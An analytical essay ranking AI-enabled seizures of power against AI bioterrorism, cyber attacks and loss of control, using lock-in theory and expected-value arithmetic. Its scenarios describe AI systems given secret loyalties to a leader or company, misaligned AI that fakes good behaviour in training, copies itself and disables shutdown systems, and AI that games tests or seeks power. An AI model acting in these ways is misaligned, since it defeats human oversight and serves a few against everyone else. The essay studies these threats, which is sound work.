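# Lasting seizure of power through AI compared with bioterrorism, cyber attacks and loss of control

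## The threats being compared, and why duration matters

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds top human experts in most of the work that matters for wealth, science and the use of force. Whoever controls such systems could use them to do much of what now takes the cooperation of thousands of people. One worry is that a person or small group might therefore use AI to take power over everyone else and hold it for a very long time. Researchers and governments also worry about terrorists using AI to make diseases, AI-led cyber attacks, and AI systems escaping human control. Money and skilled people are scarce, so anyone who works on these dangers has to judge which matter most, and that judgement depends heavily on how long the damage from each would last.

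### Four threats

A human takeover occurs when a person or small group uses AI to gain decisive power over everyone else. For example, a head of government might be near the end of a final term in a country whose army, police and tax offices run largely on AI. Allies at the company that supplies the AI systems could plant hidden instructions that make the systems obey the leader personally. The leader could then cancel the election. In earlier coups, soldiers and officials could refuse to cooperate, but here machines do most of their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe the parts of this scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Dictators today depend on supporters who can abandon them, and loyal automated forces would end that dependence. The paper also considers a company at the technological frontier that builds its own armed force from scratch.

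Bioterrorism needs far fewer conspirators. In 1995 five members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a toxic liquid on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, hoping to bring about the end of the world. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe the attack in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, then outline, in deliberately vague terms, what a similar group might do with AI. In their scenario, a biotechnology company shares a model for designing medicines with approved researchers, and somebody leaks it within weeks. An extremist group that has failed for years to engineer a virus now succeeds. The virus incubates for a long time, spreads unnoticed for months, and kills millions. The group already had the motive, and it gained *uplift*, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using AI.

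In a cyber attack, a hostile state could use thousands of AI agents to find several flaws in the software that runs another country's electricity grid and exploit them all on one winter night. Water pumps, hospitals and payment systems would fail along with the power, and engineers would need weeks to restore them. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of automated warfare, in which an exchange of such attacks escalates before any human has time to step in.

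Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. The usual cause in such scenarios is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's version, a misaligned system behaves well throughout training because good behaviour gets it deployed. By the time its developers discover the problem, it has made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. The extreme form is AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals hold decisive power.

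The four threats overlap. For example, an attacker who hacks a military's AI systems may be able to command them as well as disable them, so a cyber attack could be the first step in a human takeover.

How soon a threat arrives is separate from how long its effects last. People often confuse the two when they call bioterrorism and cyber attacks "near-term" risks and takeovers a "long-run" concern. A seizure of power could happen soon and have lasting effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a dictator whose hold on power is at first secure for only ten years. The dictator uses that time to find ways to stay for twenty more, and within those twenty years gets access to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across the board, which makes the hold indefinite. The effects of a near-term pandemic would also be permanent if it killed everyone,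 but one that killed millions might leave few traces after a few centuries.

### Lock-in of power and lock-in of values

The point at which an outcome becomes lasting is usually called *lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines an important feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations unfold. Human extinction is a lock-in event on this definition. So is the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if worldwide coordination then becomes permanently impossible.

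An outcome can count as lock-in even if change remains possible. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) had used a stricter test, which required key aspects of civilisation's future to be almost impossible to alter. That test would miss a dictator with secure power who could free everyone tomorrow but won't. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats such rulers as a central case of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge a drawback of defining lock-in through uncertainty. The definition groups a ruler who rashly fixes today's opinions in place with a society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has already thought hard. Lock-in can also be good, as with a lasting guarantee of basic human rights.

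*Power lock-in* happens when a person or small group holds decisive power and can keep it or pass it on indefinitely. *Value lock-in* concerns what the powerful want, whoever they are. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define global value lock-in as all powerful actors coming to hold values from a much smaller set than before and being very unlikely ever to adopt others. They apply the term to cases that last at least millions of years.

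Values can become fixed without a ruler to impose them. In the review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that an immortal power with stable values might take over the world, but that decentralised competition might also select the "fittest" values and make them the most common. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if developers had trained advanced AI in the 1960s, the systems would have absorbed moral defects that many people of the time saw no problem with, and might have carried them forward for generations. Power can also last while values change, as when a dynasty keeps the throne but converts to a new religion.

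Forethought believes the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of an individual or regime. If that is right, some lasting dictatorships are worse than others. A ruler who has fixed a cruel ideology in place may leave a much worse future than an equally powerful ruler who stays open to argument. Still, whoever holds decisive power when values settle has the most influence over which ones survive, so power lock-in is among the likelier ways for bad values to become permanent.

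### The future as an area under a curve

A recoverable disaster does great harm, but civilisation then returns to roughly the course it would have taken anyway. Extinction ends civilisation. A *trajectory change* leaves civilisation in existence but makes it better or worse at each later time. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguishes such changes from the short-run benefits of ordinary good deeds, such as curing a child's blindness, and from the benefits of speeding up development.

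*Existential catastrophe* covers more than extinction. The common definition, which Greaves and Tarsney repeat in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. A permanent worldwide tyranny would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Beckstead treats existential catastrophe as the extreme end of trajectory change. A permanent seizure of power that made the future only somewhat worse would be a less extreme trajectory change.

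Humanity could recover from most cyber attacks and most pandemics, even terrible ones. AI takeover is harder to classify because, as Forethought points out, AI systems that displaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks takeover would be bad for the very long run is therefore judging the quality of that civilisation. Comparing one human regime with another requires the same kind of judgement.

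The philosopher Toby Ord supplies a common measure for all these outcomes. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, v(t) stands for the value that humanity achieves per year at time t, and τ for the time at which humanity's future ends. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 (now) to t = τ

The value of changing the future is then the area between the old curve and the new one.

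Suppose the future lasts one million years, about the lifespan of a typical species, and has a steady value of 100 units a year, or 100 million units in total. A disaster that removes 20% of value for ten years loses 20 × 10 = 200 units. A change that permanently removes 1% loses 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 units, five thousand times as much, though people living through any one year might hardly notice it. The disaster would have to last 50,000 years to do equal damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources. If value is proportional to resources, that seizure would cause the permanent 1% loss in this example.

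The result holds because the permanent loss grows with the length of the future, while the temporary loss does not. If the future lasted only 200 years, the two losses would be equal.

Ord's method also measures survival and quality on the same scale. If a policy raises humanity's chance of surviving the dangers of the near future from 80% to 81%, it multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. Making every future moment 1.25% better would be worth exactly as much. Preventing extinction and preventing a lasting tyranny can therefore be compared directly, by the proportion each adds to the future's expected value.

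*Beyond Existential Risk* sets up such a contest between two of the threats considered here. Small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would cut it to zero, but would lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. The paper splits the effect of any action x, compared with a baseline b of doing nothing useful, into two parts:

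(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With K_b set at 1, the world government gains 0.01 × 1 from greater safety and loses 1 × 0.05 from a worse trajectory, a net loss of 4% of the future's value. This result depends on the words "at all future times". In a million-year future, the world government would produce a net gain if its authoritarian controls lapsed at any point in the first 200,000 years.

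Ord's method requires that value can be at least roughly added up and assigned to particular times. It leaves out parts of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. This matters for a seizure of power, which many people would think a grave wrong even if the ruler governed well. The method also requires that the change would not have happened otherwise, so by this measure, stopping one would-be dictator is worth much less if another takes the same position five years later.

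### Expected long-run loss

Nobody knows in advance whether any of the four events will happen, or what would follow. A simple product brings the uncertainties together:

expected long-run loss = chance of the event × chance that its effects persist × share of value lost

An effect persists only if it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. Ord suggests a tenth of humanity's future as a rough cut-off. The second factor is the chance that the effect persists if the event occurs, and the third is the average loss when it persists.

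Some invented figures show how the factors trade off. Suppose a major biological attack has a 20% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation and destroying all future value. The expected loss is 0.02% of future value. Suppose a seizure of power has a 2% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 25% chance of becoming permanent and removing 20% of future value. The expected loss is 0.1%, five times greater, although the seizure is only a tenth as likely as the attack. If the chance of permanence were 2.5% instead of 25%, the expected loss from the seizure would be 0.01%, half that from the attack. The ranking can therefore depend on the chance of permanence, which is among the least certain estimates in the subject.

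The product also leaves out everything temporary. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people and then ended would score zero, so its deaths have to be counted separately in the comparison.

The ranking of temporary and permanent losses depends on how much the far future counts, which people disagree about. Economists commonly discount later benefits. Ord replies that the usual financial reasons for discounting apply to money rather than to value itself. He also rejects preferring benefits simply because they come sooner, on the grounds that people matter equally whenever they live. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the permanent 1% loss in the example above shrinks from 1,000,000 units to about 100, while the loss from the ten-year disaster is still about 190. The ten-year disaster is the larger loss at any rate above roughly half a percent.

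A person may also reach this result without discounting, by expecting humanity's future to be short. But to have the same effect as discounting, the risk of extinction would have to stay at about 40% per century. A more common doubt is what Forethought calls the "wash out" objection, that the effects of present actions fade over long enough periods. Someone who accepts it will put the chance of persistence near zero for everything except, perhaps, extinction.

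A seizure of power still matters under all of these positions. A brutal regime would harm a great many people within the first decade, and extinction remains the worst case in the example even at a 1% discount rate, with a loss of about 10,000 units. The mild but permanent autocracy drops furthest. People who care mainly about the next few decades will rank it well below a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions, however long the autocracy lasts.

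## The view that seizure of power deserves top priority

Some researchers believe that extra effort is better spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power than on any other problem AI could cause. They start by pointing out that every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers. AI could end that dependence, both for rulers and for anyone trying to seize power.

### Why rulers have needed other people

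Dictators are often most at risk from their own insiders. Armitage (2026), in *Regime Fragility in the United States*, cites data from the political scientist Milan Svolik in which insiders removed two-thirds of dictators. Dictators therefore prefer loyal subordinates to able ones, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to mount a coup. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains that this preference makes the state govern badly and cope poorly with crises. AI might free dictators from this trade-off by monitoring subordinates closely or replacing them, though Gunitsky doubts that it will work as well as they hope.

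Plotters also need people, but a small part of the army can be enough. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore storm a few important buildings, take over the radio stations and announce that the army supports them. If nobody objects, everyone concludes that the announcement is true. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because they don't know how many others agree.

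Winning over the army may not be enough to hold power. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so widely unpopular that it gave way to a more democratic government. In mature democracies, plotters rarely win over the army at all, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Machines would have whatever loyalties their developers gave them, and automated workers would not strike.

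### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains in detail how someone might exploit this change. They assume that AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that robots can fully replace soldiers. They describe three risk factors: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

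Open loyalty could arise without any plot. Suppose tensions with a rival power are rising and an army is buying robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, who already commands the armed forces, insists that the robots follow presidential orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but give them no clear rule for when the two conflict. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. The head of state may not have been planning a coup when asking for obedient robots, since any leader would find them useful.

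A better rule is hard to write because courts and ministers may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and an army would not want robots that refused lawful orders whenever they were unsure. Davidson told AXRP that US law as written might not forbid a robot army that obeyed only the president, although such an army would violate the spirit of the Constitution. A president who had one could ignore the courts, use drones to send protesters home and dismiss any official who objected, all without secrecy or a brilliant AI adviser.

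An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an army or a ministry while working for somebody else, most plausibly the head of a leading AI company. This would be very hard to get away with today, because AI systems are crude at deception and many people are involved in training who might notice. Forethought expects both obstacles to shrink once AI systems do most AI research. Few humans would then watch the process, and a company far ahead of its rivals might also be far ahead of the auditors who inspect its products. Each generation of AI systems would help to build the next, so a hidden loyalty could spread from a company's internal systems to the ones an army later buys, and inspecting those systems at the time of purchase might be too late.

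A company would still run serious risks. Someone could test a stored copy of the system five years later with better methods and expose the scheme. Davidson also points out that a modern army would use hundreds of specialised AI systems, which a company's general-purpose AI might help to design but would not directly control. Making all of them secretly obey one master might be impossible.

Exclusive access to advanced AI matters even if nobody has automated the army. If everyone had AI systems equally good at strategy and hacking, people could use them to keep one another in check. But rising costs may leave only a few companies able to compete, and governments may merge those companies' projects for security. Within each project, managers may restrict the most dangerous capabilities to a few senior people, while AI replaces the researchers who use the best models today. A few executives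 or officials could then command millions of AI workers, using them to get political advice, design new weapons in secret, or hack into a state's existing military robots.

The risk factors can also reinforce one another, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar illustrate with a fictional US government programme called Project Prometheus. Its director replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then has those systems build a secret loyalty to him into all later systems, including those that run the army's drones and tanks. No outside organisation has AI good enough to discover this. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

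### Power through wealth and confusion

Hadshar thinks coups are only part of the danger. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she adds economic routes to power, which work through wealth, and "epistemic" routes, which work through people's understanding of events. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she says she gives these routes more weight than Davidson does.

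Labour gives ordinary people leverage because they can withhold it. If AI could do all economically valuable work, strikes would lose their force, and governments would get most of their revenue from AI companies instead of workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation. A government that no longer needed its citizens could still hold elections while losing its practical reasons to keep them healthy, educated and content.

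Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what might follow. Hadshar puts oil's share of state revenue at about 70% in the Gulf states, which allow little political representation, and about 90% in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the money as its own. In Norway, a healthy democracy, the share is about 30%. Strong institutions may have protected Norway, in which case other democracies might also survive automation. But Norway may instead have been protected by its lower dependence on oil, and these cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. Hadshar expects AI eventually to supply nearly all government revenue, a share so far above Norway's that its example offers little reassurance.

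AI would also let money buy more labor than it does now. A billionaire cannot hire a million skilled people overnight, and many of them would refuse to do objectionable work. With enough computer chips, a billionaire could run a million copies of an AI system that would do nearly anything it was told to do.

People who noticed they were losing power would have good reason to resist, so the success of a seizure of power depends heavily on whether they notice. Events might move too fast for anyone to follow without an AI adviser, and the adviser might subtly favour the company that built it. Hadshar calls this the least studied of the routes. Fears about misinformation have often proved exaggerated, and she accepts that AI could make checking facts much easier for everyone. Her main concern is that the powerful would have better AI systems than the journalists and judges who are supposed to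 restrain them.

In Hadshar's main scenario, the routes combine over six years. In 2029, a fictional American company, Apex AI, builds AI that matches human scientists at AI research. This sets off an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. Competitors, including some in China, start their own within months. The US government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

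By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the most important decisions about military purchases and income redistribution. Apex then proposes to merge with a competitor, Paradox AI. The new company would have 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems. The president tries to block the merger, but economic models from the council's AI systems, which all run on Apex technology, predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse and let China take the lead. The president's proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their AI assistants about the merger hear that it is good for the country, but most of those assistants come from Apex or Paradox.

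By 2035 American output is three times its earlier level, and the rest of the world has barely grown. AI systems from the two companies draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other members learn. The executives could now seize the council outright, but they don't need to, because every major decision already goes their way. Nobody in the story ever sends in troops or cancels an election.

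### How the danger ranks against the others

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Davidson how high AI-enabled coups should rank among the dangers of advanced AI. Davidson placed them "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance. But he considers coups more important "on the margin" because they are more neglected, meaning they receive less effort relative to the size of the problem. He therefore thinks an additional researcher would do more good working on coups than on AI takeover. He also ranks coups above AI-assisted bioterrorism and cyber attacks.

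Coups and AI takeover rank close together here because they resemble each other. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) describes the two in parallel steps. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, either for itself because it is misaligned (an AI takeover) or for the small group that controls it (a coup). Davidson also thinks the two are about equally likely. Because both depend on AI seizing power, anyone who doubts that AI could overpower a modern state has a reason to worry less about both.

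Davidson ranks coups above bioterrorism mostly because of people's motives. Very few people want everyone to die, and society only has to keep the most dangerous AI systems away from those few. Even a successful attack would probably fall short of extinction, particularly if defenders use AI to prepare. Powerful people also have a strong reason to help, because a pandemic would threaten them too. But many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI as a normal part of their jobs, so they would not have to steal anything or evade a ban to start. They could also keep power once they had seized it, so Davidson finds it easier to imagine lasting effects from a coup than from an attack.

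Davidson prefaced these reasons by saying, "I haven't thought in depth about this comparison." The argument about motive seems strong, because ambition is far more common than a wish for human extinction. The claim about access is weaker, because it assumes that developers will notice when their systems give terrorists serious help and will then restrict those systems. Davidson concedes that this might at some point require a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download.

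Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar view in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he discusses individuals and small groups that might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, then writes that we should worry "likely substantially more so" about people using AI to seize or wield power. He argues that today's autocracies can be only as cruel as the people who carry out their orders, and that AI would remove that limit. He gives cyber attacks less attention than biological ones because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. His greater worry about seizure of power supports Davidson's ranking of it above terrorism, but does not settle whether it outranks loss of control.

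Amodei lists the actors who worry him in order of severity. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines strong AI with autocratic government and an existing high-tech surveillance system. Democracies with advanced AI come next, since tools that need few operators could let a government get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army on its own people. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third, because their governments could seize the machines. AI companies come last. They have the expertise and computers but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

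Amodei admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to rank AI companies. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), whose author does not run an AI company, also puts governments first. It attributes most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government, assuming that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. The two riskiest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Companies acting alone pose a smaller risk because their own governments can see them becoming too powerful and stop them.

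### Rivals with AI of their own

A would-be dictator with superhuman AI is much less dangerous if everyone else has it too. In April 2025 Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the top score on a well-known test of difficult science questions, and expected the number of leading AI projects to fall. It had not fallen by June 2026, when *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra 2026) found the same three companies within a few months of one another, as they had been for about two years. On this evidence, no company yet has the lead that secret loyalties and exclusive access require. But the gap could be wider than it looks, because companies use their newest models internally for months before releasing them.

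Cotra warns that a short lead could quickly become an enormous one. If AI makes research ten times faster, a company that is three months ahead has a lead worth thirty months of progress at the old speed. Whether rivals could hold each other back therefore depends on how sharply progress accelerates, which is hard to judge from how close the race is today. Amodei raises the same worry in reply to people who expect defensive drones and better cyber security to solve the problem, since those defences would need AI about as capable as the attacker's.

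Davidson suggests that two developers with similarly capable AI could also inspect each other's systems for secret loyalties. An army could let one company's AI operate a robot while giving another company's AI the power to switch it off.

None of this helps much against a head of state whose AI systems are openly loyal, so this objection applies least to that route. Other people may have excellent AI, but they cannot install it on the government's robots, and it has no legal authority to issue a permit or cancel an arrest.

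### Armies, courts and voters

The military routes depend on armies handing a great deal of control to AI. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that the US military will do this soon. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid. Human pilots fly most of the drones in service that the military calls AI-enabled, and people still have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. The military is also slow to change, and its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

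Steckler is writing about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but a human plotter who relied on such systems would face the same obstacles. The argument is persuasive as a description of 2026, and it makes a fully automated military coup in the near future look unlikely. It is less informative about a period of very rapid progress. Hadshar, discussing slow procurement with 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years because its leaders feared that the Nazis would build the bomb first. She worries most about an army that moves slowly for years and then hurries, because it will have had little practice in vetting AI. Plotters would not need to automate the whole army, and Davidson thinks it could be enough for 10% of its AI systems to be loyal to them if the rest did nothing in a crisis.

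Courts, legislatures and voters would also resist. Mature democracies have been very good at resisting military coups, but less good at stopping elected leaders who gradually dismantle checks on their power. Venezuela had been a healthy democracy for decades before it became authoritarian without the use of AI, though the process took years and met fierce opposition. AI could help such a leader by giving better political advice than the opposition has, and by replacing officials who would otherwise refuse orders or warn the public.

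A broader objection is that almost nobody wants this outcome, including most of today's rich and powerful, who would lose their influence along with everyone else. Hadshar replies that events may be too fast or too confusing for people to organise in time. She adds that powerful countries and companies already pursue a dominant position in AI, even though this encourages everyone else to race.

Fear of the AI may restrain some plotters. A leader who suspects that an army of robots has goals of its own would be foolish to stage a coup with it, since the robots might end up in charge. Davidson agrees that this fear would help, but expects many leaders to be overconfident. A coup could also succeed at first with AI that only seemed loyal, making an AI takeover easier.

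### From one country to the world

Even a complete seizure of power in one country would leave most of the world outside the new ruler's control. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar acknowledges that taking over one institution may be a long way from making all the important decisions about the future.

One possible path is for a country to outgrow the rest of the world until it produces more than 99% of world output. No country now produces more than a quarter. If a country with that share tripled its economy while all others stayed the same size, as the United States does in the Apex scenario, its share would rise to half. To reach 99%, its economy would have to grow to about 300 times its current size, a little over eight doublings, while the others still did not grow. A country might get further by being first to claim resources in space, if it could defend them, but Hadshar regards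 all of these economic routes as quite speculative.

A coup in the country that leads in AI could make such dominance more likely. Davidson thinks a democratic United States would probably share some of its advantage, because its companies would compete to sell AI abroad and many of its citizens value trade and friendly relations with other countries. A dictator could force those companies to charge extortionate prices or refuse to sell at all. Conquest might also become easier, though nuclear weapons would be an obstacle. Amodei is not confident that they would deter a country with vastly superior AI, which might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack.

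A seizure of power could be dangerous even if no single ruler won everything. Amodei also describes a world of several autocratic blocs, none strong enough to conquer the others, in which each government uses AI to control its own population. A ruler who controlled only one small country could do terrible harm there, but would probably hold only a tiny part of humanity's long-run resources. For anyone concerned mainly with the very long run, the priority of this threat therefore depends largely on what happens in the few countries that lead in AI.

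Davidson considers the United States the most important case, but he thinks this kind of takeover is more likely in autocracies such as China and Russia, where the leader has fewer checks to remove. China is also a leader in AI. Davidson says preventing a takeover in autocracies sometimes seems "a bit hopeless" to him, and his main suggestion is to encourage people there who still have some power to act before their leader does.

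## The view that loss of control should come first

Davidson would have the next researcher work on coups, but he still ranks AI takeover as the more important danger. Others think loss of control should come first outright. A would-be dictator needs AI that obeys, and they doubt that anyone knows how to make AI obey a person once it is far more capable than people.

Paul Christiano argued for urgent action on loss of control in Toronto in November 2026, at the annual Hinton Lectures hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans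 do today. He said a US president who tried to stop them would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Even if nobody died, he said, a takeover would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

### How training could produce AI that seeks power

People who put loss of control first argue that developers are trying to build systems more capable than people, and will probably succeed. The developers' training methods reward high scores, which may leave the systems with goals that nobody intended. More power would help a system reach almost any such goal, and people may be unable to correct a system that outmatches them.

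Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, see no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point to the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AI research might follow a similar course. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano estimates that AI could fully automate this research in several months to several years. In the intelligence explosion that might follow, developers would have little time to notice and fix a fault in one generation of systems before the next arrived.

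Such faults are likely because developers can't simply write a goal into a modern AI system. They give it tasks, score the results, and adjust it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A system can score well by doing the job or by producing something that only looks good to the grader. For example, a system asked to repair software might alter the tests that check the repair. High scores are least reliable when the work is too hard for the grader to check, which will happen more often as systems surpass people. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton and Christiano called training on human ratings a temporary band-aid for this reason, and that Christiano believes AI systems are already learning to game their grades.

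Cheating on a test is still a long way from trying to take over, but the two are linked because money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, applies this to reinforcement learning, a common form of training in which a system learns to maximise a reward. He argues that such a system would do best by taking complete control of its reward, if it could do so confidently, and that this would require blocking human control. A proof by Turner and colleagues, cited in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), gives the general idea some mathematical support. It shows that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategies tend to acquire and keep power. However, the proof concerns ideal strategies, and real training produces systems that are far from ideal.

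Even a system with unintended goals might have no reason to attempt a takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that a system would make the attempt only if it saw a realistic chance of success. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that agents who each have power often end up cooperating or avoiding one another, so misaligned AI would probably not subjugate or kill people. This argument seems plausible while people still have something to trade or a credible threat to make, but it is less reassuring in the world Christiano describes, where they would have neither.

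People could try to switch the system off, but according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), to succeed they would need enough information to recognise the problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop it. An electricity company might have the legal right to shut down the AI that runs its grid, but no staff left who could run the grid without it. Christiano also expects a hostile system to find human allies. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that it could "play off humans with conflicting goals".

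If people failed to stop such a system early, they might never get another chance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom the claim that an unfriendly superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Protecting its goals, like acquiring power, would help it achieve them. People who accept this argument therefore treat an AI takeover as permanent almost by default, whereas a human dictator would have to solve problems such as ageing, succession and rebellion.

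Failure is not certain. Cohen describes several ways to remove the incentive to seize control, such as training systems to imitate people, to avoid actions with uncertain results, or to care only about the near future. All appear to make systems less capable, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to avoid them. Researchers have also found that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger systems. Christiano, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gave no single current approach a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's hope that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. That would mean relying on them before anyone knows whether they are trustworthy.

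### Whether a dictator could control the AI

This argument poses a problem for anyone planning to rule through AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, develops it in *Control Inversion* (2025). He argues that superintelligent AI would absorb power from people rather than grant it to them. Being the first company or government to build it would "merely determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world". If he is right, racing to build it in order to dominate others is self-defeating.

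For Aguirre, control of an AI system means that people can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks people would lose any contest with a system that was faster and better at strategy. He also thinks control would become meaningless even if the system did not resist. He compares the situation to that of a chief executive for whom a year of the company's business passes in what feels like a week. Even if every employee were loyal, the executive could do little except approve decisions that others had already made. Commercial and military competition would also push developers to hand more decisions to AI.

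A dictator would be in the same position as this executive, or perhaps a worse one, after removing many of the people who could have helped check the AI's work. On this view, human takeover cannot be a lasting danger until somebody solves the control problem, so loss of control has to come first.

Davidson replies that a coup needs only AI that seems loyal. Suppose a president replaces the army with robots, uses them to close the courts and the legislature, and governs for two years before the robots stop obeying. By then, the president's rule has removed most of the people and institutions that might have resisted the AI. Uncontrollable AI would therefore shorten some human dictatorships without preventing the coups that began them.

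This argument lowers the expected loss from a seizure of power, but it doesn't settle which risk should come first. In the invented example from the first section, a seizure of power had a 25% chance of becoming permanent and an expected loss of 0.1% of future value. Suppose there is also a 60% chance that nobody can control superintelligence, and that in those cases AI eventually displaces any dictator who would otherwise have ruled permanently. The chance of permanent human rule after a seizure then falls to 10%, and the expected loss from it to 0.04%. Preventing the coups that end in AI rule would still matter, because it would remove one route to AI takeover. How much it would matter depends partly on whether AI rule would be worse than a human dictatorship.

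Aguirre's argument also applies less well to rulers who never build superintelligence. A head of state could suppress protests with robots no smarter than human police, then ban further AI research. Keeping power indefinitely would be harder, since the ban would also have to work abroad. Aguirre accepts that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, if developers can prove a system's properties mathematically and expand its abilities slowly and with extreme care. He thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current practice. Unfortunately, a dictator without serious rivals would not face the competitive pressure that prevents companies from moving this slowly.

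### The evidence in late 2026

Evidence from 2026 reveals a good deal about training and testing, but very little about whether an AI takeover would last. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, sort failures into three levels. "Deviation" is minor and easily contained. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. No strict loss of control has happened so far, so the evidence for a lasting takeover is indirect.

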